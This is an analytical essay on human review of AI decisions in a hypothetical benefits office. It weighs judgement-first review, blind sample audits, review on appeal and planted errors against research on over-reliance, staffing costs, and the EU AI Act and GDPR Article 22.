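Clerks who decide some files without the AI keep up their skills, and their answers also provide a check on the AI's. An office can arrange this in two ways. In judgement-first review, the clerk records a decision on each file before seeing the AI's, and the office then resolves any disagreement. In a blind audit, clerks decide a random sample of files without seeing the AI's answers, and the office compares the two sets afterwards. In both designs, clerks have a decision to make on every file they review, whether or not the AI has made a mistake.

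### Committing to an answer first

People who see an answer before thinking about a question tend to stay close to that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Designs that make people think first are called cognitive forcing functions.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "forcing" designs on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while the forcing designs made others decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. But over all the questions, forcing made no significant difference to performance. The three designs also didn't differ significantly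 from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

One reason forcing produces no overall gain is that it also makes people rely less on the AI's correct answers, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. This matters more in the benefits office, where the AI gives 199 correct answers for each wrong one.

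Professionals showed a similar pattern in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately and eight made provisional diagnoses first. On the findings experts agree on most easily, those who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall, they were 90% accurate, compared with 91% for the others and 94% for the AI alone. The experiment was too small to detect such slight differences in accuracy. The researchers also found no difference in time, although they had expected the extra step to slow people down.

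Once they saw the AI's answers, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and they kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements. The same habit would add many errors in the benefits office. Suppose clerks working alone get 2% of files wrong, and never the same files as the AI. They would disagree with it on 250 files a month and be wrong about 200 of them. If they kept their own answers as often as the radiologists did, the office would make about 190 wrong decisions a month, compared with 50 if it had simply followed the AI. If a colleague settled the disagreements instead, and got 90% of them right, only 25 would remain. The accuracy of judgement-first review of a very reliable AI therefore depends heavily on who makes the final decision.

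England's breast-screening programme has long used a version of this design without AI. Two people read each mammogram, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements, but only some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices in more than 1.1 million women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Hiding the decision therefore sent more of the first reader's recalls to a third opinion, but did not make second readers challenge more of the cases the first had cleared.

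A slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision (22.1% against 20.6%), and cancer detection did not differ significantly. The centres chose for themselves whether to hide the decision, and first readers also recalled fewer women at centres that hid it, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

More recent evidence on AI is no more favourable to answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Answering first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for consulting GPT-4 from the start. That difference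 was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

The trial also revealed an easily avoidable problem with having physicians answer first, because they pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was told to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The benefits office should store the AI's decision before the clerk types anything, or the AI may simply agree with the clerk.

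Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also fail to protect people from bad advice. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who had judged each recording first still became less accurate after seeing the failing AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence.

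### Whether explanations increase deference

Another way to engage reviewers is to show them the AI's reasons, but this can make them more deferential. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

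The researchers, from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, have since reported a less favourable result. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who read the rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced, and overrode the AI less often when it was wrong. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the earlier abstract had reported that both groups with AI did better than people alone. The panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard for which new ideas deserve support. The result is worrying for a benefits office because fluent rationales were most persuasive when the AI recommended rejection.

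Explanations helped in a different kind of task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI that got 60% of them right. With explanations from a language model, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest among the kinds of support tested.

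The difference may lie in how easily a reader can check the explanation. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A reader can test an argument about a logic question using the question alone, but cannot confirm from a proposal that an invention will succeed. With an explanation that reads "net monthly pay, third payslip, line 4", the clerk could go straight to the evidence, which would not be possible with a page of plausible reasoning.

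Explanations may also help reviewers judge when they are right. Digital Health Insights reports on a study in which explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. That could help a clerk decide when to ask a colleague.

### Re-deciding a random sample

A blind audit avoids most of these influences, because the clerk never sees the AI's answer or its reasons. The office draws files at random and removes the AI's decision from each. A clerk then decides each case in full, and the office sends any disagreement to a second person who doesn't know which answer came from the AI.

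*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems that grade medical notes, adds two useful rules: auditors should decide in advance how they will resolve disagreements, and they should separate questions with a definite answer from those on which competent people can differ. If two income figures differ, somebody has misread the payslip. But people may disagree about whether an applicant made "reasonable efforts" to find work without anyone having made an error, so several clerks would have to judge the same file to show whether the AI's answer falls within the normal range.

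Suppose the AI's true error rate is p. The chance that n randomly chosen files contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 600 files contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/600, or 0.5%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a supplier's claim of a 0.1% error rate, the office would need 3,000 files with no errors.

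An office whose AI errs in 0.5% of cases would find three errors in 600 files on average, and three errors are compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The rule also assumes that the audit detects every error. If it detects only 80%, because the clerk sometimes misreads a smudged figure just as the AI did, 600 apparently clean files give an upper bound of 0.63% on the error rate.

Audits give early warning of large faults. If the office spreads its 600 files over the month, it audits 30 a day. The faulty update in the earlier example, which added 60 errors a day, would have a 98% chance of showing up in the first day's sample. A slow decline in accuracy is much harder to detect. If the error rate doubled to 1%, the office would find about six errors a month instead of three. But even if the rate hadn't changed, it would find six or more in about one month in 12.

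The sample also gives little information about small groups. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, only about 30 of them will be in the sample, and finding no errors in those 30 files shows only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. An office that suspects a problem in such a group has to sample it more heavily.

The main limitation of auditing a sample is that it does nothing directly for the people outside it. Of the 50 applicants who receive a wrong decision each month, about 47 would not be in the audit. Ghanem (2026) hypothesizes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that, in software security, auditing a sample catches more errors than having a person approve each action when volumes are high. Nobody has tested this yet. In the benefits office, auditing 6% of files can catch at most about 6% of errors, so it would beat even poor case-by-case review only if the errors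 it found led to wider corrections. If one misread foreign pension led the supplier to fix a fault behind 20 of the month's 50 errors, the audit would from then on spare 20 people a month a wrong decision, nearly all of them outside the sample.

### How a regulator could test review

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two extremes. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that reviewers have been trained and told about over-reliance. The benefits office could pass even if its clerks caught no errors. Alternatively, researchers could watch reviewers at work for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. This is much more informative but expensive, the results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear whether to repeat the test after every software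 update or change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two, using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt.

Ghanem proposes indicators that an organisation could collect as it works. They include how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's, how long they take compared with the time available, how many planted errors they catch, and how quickly they can halt the system in a drill. Ghanem also proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing".

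That is a sensible warning sign, but only when there is enough data. If the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000, a full-time clerk who catches half its errors will make no correct overrides in about one month in seven.

An override rate that matches the error rate proves little either, because wrongful overrides count towards it as much as corrections do. If clerks changed 50 randomly chosen files a month, the two rates would match, but the office would end up with about 100 wrong decisions instead of 50. The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. In research described in Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of task-relevant information, but these overrides were no more accurate.

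A regulator therefore needs to recheck the overrides and audit a random sample of the decisions that clerks approved. Suppose the clerks made 75 overrides, of which 25 were right, and an audit of 600 approved files finds two errors. That suggests about 33 errors among all the approved files, so the clerks would have caught 25 of 58 errors, or 43%. But with only two errors in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from four to about 120, and the catch rate anywhere from 86% down to 17%. The regulator could be confident that these overrides did more harm than good, but would need a much larger audit, or planted errors, to estimate precisely how many errors the clerks miss.

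Judgement-first review produces better records. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes that can be distinguished when the person's first answer is recorded. If the person was right and the AI wrong, the person either kept their answer or switched to the AI's, which is over-reliance. If the AI was right and the person wrong, the person either accepted the correction or stubbornly refused it. When the two agree from the start, the record shows nothing about reliance. In the benefits office, only about 250 files a month would be informative, and only 50 of those could show over-reliance.

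### The cost in hours

Suppose a full decision takes 20 minutes, clerks working alone get 2% of files wrong, and a colleague spends another 20 minutes on each disagreement. The table also includes a lighter version of judgement-first review, in which the clerk spends an extra minute reading the income from the payslip before seeing the AI's figure. The table leaves out the time spent settling disagreements about that figure.

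| Design | Files a person examines | AI errors among them | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 10,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Income figure first, then ordinary review | 10,000 | 50 | 567 |
| Full judgement first | 10,000 | 50 | 3,417 |
| Blind audit of 600 files | 600 | 3 | 205 |

Full judgement-first review would take about 21 full-time clerks instead of two or three. The office would be paying people to do all the work it bought the AI to do, in order to cut wrong decisions from 50 a month to 25. That might be worthwhile for decisions about taking children into care, but hardly for routine benefit claims. The lighter version is affordable and gets the clerk to open the payslip, though it would not help catch errors elsewhere in the file.

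The blind audit takes about half as many hours as ordinary review. In roughly the 400 hours it now spends on review, the office could audit 600 random files and also give clerks 12 minutes for each of the 1,000 decisions where the AI's confidence is lowest. Nobody would then look at most of the other files unless an applicant complained.

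## Keep, narrow or replace the duty to review each decision

An office that audits a sample and reads only doubtful decisions leaves most files unread. A lawmaker who finds that unacceptable can keep the duty to review each decision and try to ensure that reviewers examine each one properly. A lawmaker who thinks the duty achieves little can narrow it to the cases where human review helps most, or replace it with duties on the office. Narrowing looks the most promising for the benefits office, but it conflicts with a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewing every decision, even carelessly, appears to avoid that ban.

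### Green's case for replacing it

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the paper's criticism doesn't extend to audits.

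Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them, and none of the policies that demand meaningful input defines it. Staff who use their discretion often use it badly. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be right three times as often as they were.

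The other complaint is that oversight gives flawed algorithms false legitimacy. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool has no purpose if it can only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, and that a court that doubted the tool's accuracy should have examined it.

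Oversight also helps the people in charge shift blame to staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks staff should answer only for tasks they could reasonably be expected to perform.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. They would first rule out uses that violate rights no matter how accurate the system is, then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would first have to show by experiment that people could provide it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,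 already does for surveillance technology.

Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Under this approach, the benefits AI could calculate an applicant's income, while people would mostly decide whether the applicant had made "reasonable efforts" to find work.

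Much of this evidence concerns tools far less reliable than the benefits AI, so it is a better argument against using human review to excuse a bad system than against reviewing a good one. Testing reviewers in advance is also harder when errors are rare. If the office tested its clerks on a batch in which half the AI's decisions were wrong, it would probably overestimate their catch rate, just as radiologists missed fewer cancers in a test session than in the clinic. A test at the real error rate would need 10,000 files to include 50 errors. Approval in advance also would not help an applicant whose payslip the AI misreads a year later.

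### Keeping the duty and testing the reviewer

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises similar concerns but would require more of reviewers. People stay competent to oversee a task by practising it, and the AI now does the task for them. The article therefore calls for rules that require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", and for regular work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

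At present the office must assign competent, trained people with authority to intervene. Under the stricter rule, it would have to show inspectors that these people stop wrong decisions. Only planted errors or an audit could show that, so the rule would in effect require one or the other. It would also need a limit on wrongful overrides, because otherwise clerks could pass the test by objecting to everything. To address Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of the AI Act's focus on providers, the rule would have to bind deployers.

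A test that the office runs on itself works only if the office wants to know the answer. Institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory, doesn't depend on the office's goodwill. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust of the powerful. Officials face elections, for example, and courts can overrule them. A lawmaker who applied this idea to AI oversight would require the office to publish evidence of how well its reviewers perform, let applicants challenge the results, and change its outside auditors periodically so that they don't go easy on it to win repeat business.

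Several people could share the hardest decisions. The AI Act partly does this by requiring two people to check each biometric match, but the group would need a third person to gain much from pooling its judgements. These measures also have drawbacks, because a new auditor knows less about the system than the old one did, and groups sometimes amplify their members' mistakes.

Distrust of this kind mainly improves reviewers' motives. If the former employees' accounts are right, it would have made it hard for Cigna to hide that doctors signed refusals in batches. It would help less with an honest clerk who has stopped expecting errors, although a published catch rate would reveal the problem. The most thorough remedy, a full human judgement on every file, would take the benefits office over 3,300 hours a month, not counting the time to settle disagreements with the AI.

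### Being heard, and having someone to answer

Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it corrected few errors. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies two reasons for this in the literature on fairness. One is that a person should be accountable for what an AI system does, because the system itself cannot be liable. The other is empathy. In the paper's example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly, learns of an undiagnosed illness or duties at home, and arranges extra time. An AI that applied one standard to everyone might mark the work accurately and still treat the student unfairly. The paper concludes that the AI Act only partly supports these aims.

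A clerk who approves a file unread learns nothing about the applicant and so offers no empathy. The teacher helped by talking to the student, but even a conscientious clerk has no time to phone anyone in 2.4 minutes.

A clerk who approves a decision without reading the file can't properly account for it, even though the clerk's name is on the approval. Accountability means giving reasons for a decision and putting it right if it was wrong, and this clerk can give no reasons. The benefits office can be held liable even if none of its staff read the decision. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that under UK data protection law the organisation in charge of the data may face a fine and owe compensation.

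A nominal reviewer can make a decision harder to contest. Article 22's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only if the decision was solely automated. An office that presents a clerk's signature as a human decision can make it look as though those rights don't apply. Benefits applicants may still have an ordinary appeal under benefits law, but job candidates often have nothing similar. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, looked at automated recruitment. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

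Another reason for review is respect for human autonomy. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło traces the AI Act's oversight rules to the principle that people should remain the final arbiters of how they use AI. He wants people to be aware of what AI systems do, and a reviewer who signs a file without reading it is not. However, this principle does not clearly require a person to review every file. People also stay in charge if a council decides which benefits the AI may handle and a manager can halt it.

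Someone who believes that only a human should refuse another person a benefit will not accept this, whatever share of errors reviewers catch. But that belief better supports a rule like California's, under which a clinician makes the decision, than one under which a clerk checks a decision the AI has already made.

### Review for those who ask

An appeal gives applicants a hearing, and it also raises error prevalence. People usually know their own income, so those whom the AI has wronged are more likely to challenge its decision. In odds, the effect is

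odds of error among appeals = odds of error among all refusals × (share of wrongly refused people who appeal / share of rightly refused people who appeal)

Suppose 10 of the benefits office's 2,000 monthly refusals are wrong, and 60% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 5% of the others. The office receives about 106 appeals, six of them justified. Wrong refusals make up 5.7% of the cases the clerks review, up from 0.5% when they review every refusal. The appeals take about 35 hours a month at 20 minutes each. The clerks' work is also easier because an applicant who appeals can point to the wrong figure.

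All of this depends on whether applicants can tell that something is wrong. If the letter gives only "not eligible" as the reason, people wrongly refused may appeal no more often than anyone else, which would leave the prevalence of errors among appeals at 0.5%. If it includes the monthly income the AI used, they can compare that with their payslips. The letter should also state accurately who made the decision, because people who believe a clerk has already checked their file have less reason to ask for a review.

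Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know they can ask, or they lack the means to, and a remedy may come slowly. In this example, the AI wrongly refuses four people a month who never appeal. Green adds that the person who hears the appeal may be no better at judging the algorithm than any other reviewer. One of Cigna's doctors, for example, upheld a refusal that an independent reviewer later reversed. The office could reduce that risk by having a clerk decide each appeal from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer.

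With better AI, errors would also become rare for the clerk who hears appeals. At an error rate of 0.1%, only two refusals a month would be wrong, and about one appeal in 84 would be justified. Errors would still be about 12 times as common among appealed refusals as among refusals in general.

A duty to review all adverse decisions would protect people who never appeal, but it wouldn't make errors more common in the queue. Selective deferral does make them more common, but it misses the AI's confident mistakes. Appeals can catch some of these, because applicants know their own wages however confident the AI is. In the earlier example, 15 wrong decisions a month took effect because the AI was sure of them. If three of those were refusals, about two would come back on appeal. The other 12 would be grants, which hardly anyone would challenge, so the office would need an audit to find them.

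### What Article 14 allows

The AI Act probably permits most of these designs. Wojdyło concludes that it imposes no general duty to involve a person in each decision. He thinks the office may check reversible decisions afterwards, and only selected ones, such as those that applicants contest. He also recommends testing a sample of uncontested decisions. A person must be able to examine each irreversible decision before it takes effect. His example is an AI that watches thousands of students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating, who then lose their chance to sit it.

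A refused benefit is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. The office can reverse the refusal and pay the arrears, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. A lawyer could therefore argue that a person must check every refusal of an urgent benefit before it takes effect, but that the AI may grant the same benefit without review.

Lawyers could also disagree about how much leeway the word "commensurate" allows. Wojdyło accepts that a system with small risks may need only periodic monitoring, but warns against using proportionality to drop an oversight measure altogether. He thinks some high-volume systems may have to run less efficiently for oversight to be real. He also considers and rejects a much looser reading, under which the Act specifies whom to put in charge of oversight but doesn't require deployers to carry it out. He replies that deployers must follow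 the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures.

Wojdyło presents his conclusions as only one possible interpretation, and official guidance may be slow to arrive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes lawmakers for postponing the high-risk rules without fixing their design. As a result, she argues, providers may still lack a technical standard when the new deadline arrives. She adds that a single standard for healthcare, policing and education may work in one field and mean almost nothing in another.

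### The obstacle in Article 22

Data protection law is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the benefits AI decides 9,000 cases alone and clerks carefully review the other 1,000. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify this problem of "selective automation on subsets of data subjects". The clerks contribute plenty to the process as a whole, but nothing to the decisions on 9,000 people. Article 22 gives its right to the individual, which suggests that those 9,000 decisions are solely automated however well the clerks handle the rest. Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to settle such questions clearly and consistently.

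One of those questions is whether a decision must actually have a significant effect on someone or only be capable of having one. A reading based on actual effects might help an office that automates only grants. But Shoosmiths treats any decision on whether to allocate welfare benefits as having a legal effect, which would include a grant.

The table shows how each design probably stands under the two laws. The entries are inferences from these readings, and no court has ruled on the designs.

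| Design | Article 14 of the AI Act | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews every decision first | Allowed, if the clerk can really intervene | Outside the ban, if the review is meaningful |
| Clerk reviews only refusals | Probably allowed | Grants are probably solely automated |
| AI decides when confident | Probably allowed if the office can reverse the decision | Confident decisions are probably solely automated |
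| Audit of a sample afterwards | Probably allowed, alongside a way to contest decisions | Does not change how the original decisions count |
| Review on request | Probably allowed if the office can reverse the decision | A safeguard for automated decisions, which still need a legal basis |
| Planted errors | Fits the duty to guard against over-reliance | Does not replace review, but can help show that it is meaningful |

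A benefits office can lawfully automate decisions if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, so selective deferral would normally need such a law. Planting errors in copies of closed files raises a smaller legal difficulty. The copies still contain personal data, so the office needs a legal basis for reusing them.

An office without a law that authorises automation is under pressure to have a clerk review every file and to make that review meaningful. A 2025 Austrian judgment suggests how a court might assess the review. According to Shoosmiths, the court gave weight to training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion of the outcome with the person concerned, and a right to independent review. This is encouraging for an office with a very accurate AI, because the office can do all these things without overturning many decisions.

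The UK has removed much of this pressure. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in effect since 5 February 2026. Strict limits remain for special category data, such as health information. A British office could probably let an AI decide income-based claims and offer review afterwards, but it would have much less freedom with disability claims.

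The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. The law firm Wiggin says the draft treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, and defines "decision" broadly. According to an article published by Chambers, employers can now either admit that a process is automated and add the safeguards, or redesign it so that people are meaningfully involved. An organisation that takes the first option no longer has to pretend that a person reviews every decision.

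The EU has considered a similar change. The European Commission proposed that Article 22 no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states later left the proposal out.

### Where the positions part

If the purpose of review is to correct errors, the office should assign clerks to the files where they correct more errors than they introduce. With a very accurate AI, that will rarely be every file. If the purpose is to give people a hearing, review on request does this better than a check the applicant never sees. A person is needed on every file only if one believes that a human being must make each decision, and that person must then do much more than approve the AI's answer.

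Supporters of narrowing or replacing the duty also have to trust a measured error rate. The benefits AI may be wrong in 0.5% of cases today and in many more after a faulty update, and someone who doubts the supplier's figure will want people to keep reading files as a safeguard. A random audit can provide some of that protection for far less work. A lawmaker could therefore let an office review fewer decisions only while independent audits support the claimed error rate, and restore fuller review after a major update until new audit results come in. This would give "commensurate" a definite meaning. The auditors would still have to sample small groups more heavily.

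The hardest disagreement is over who should bear the errors that nobody notices. Full review can harm people, even though it seems fairest because everyone gets the same check. In the earlier example, clerks who overturned 0.5% of correct decisions turned about 40 rightful grants a month into refusals, while the AI had wrongly refused only 10 people. Review on request spares those 40 people but does not help wrongly refused applicants who never appeal. An office that chose it could use some of the staff time it saved to help people appeal, and to pay arrears to everyone affected by a fault found through an appeal or audit, including those who never complained.
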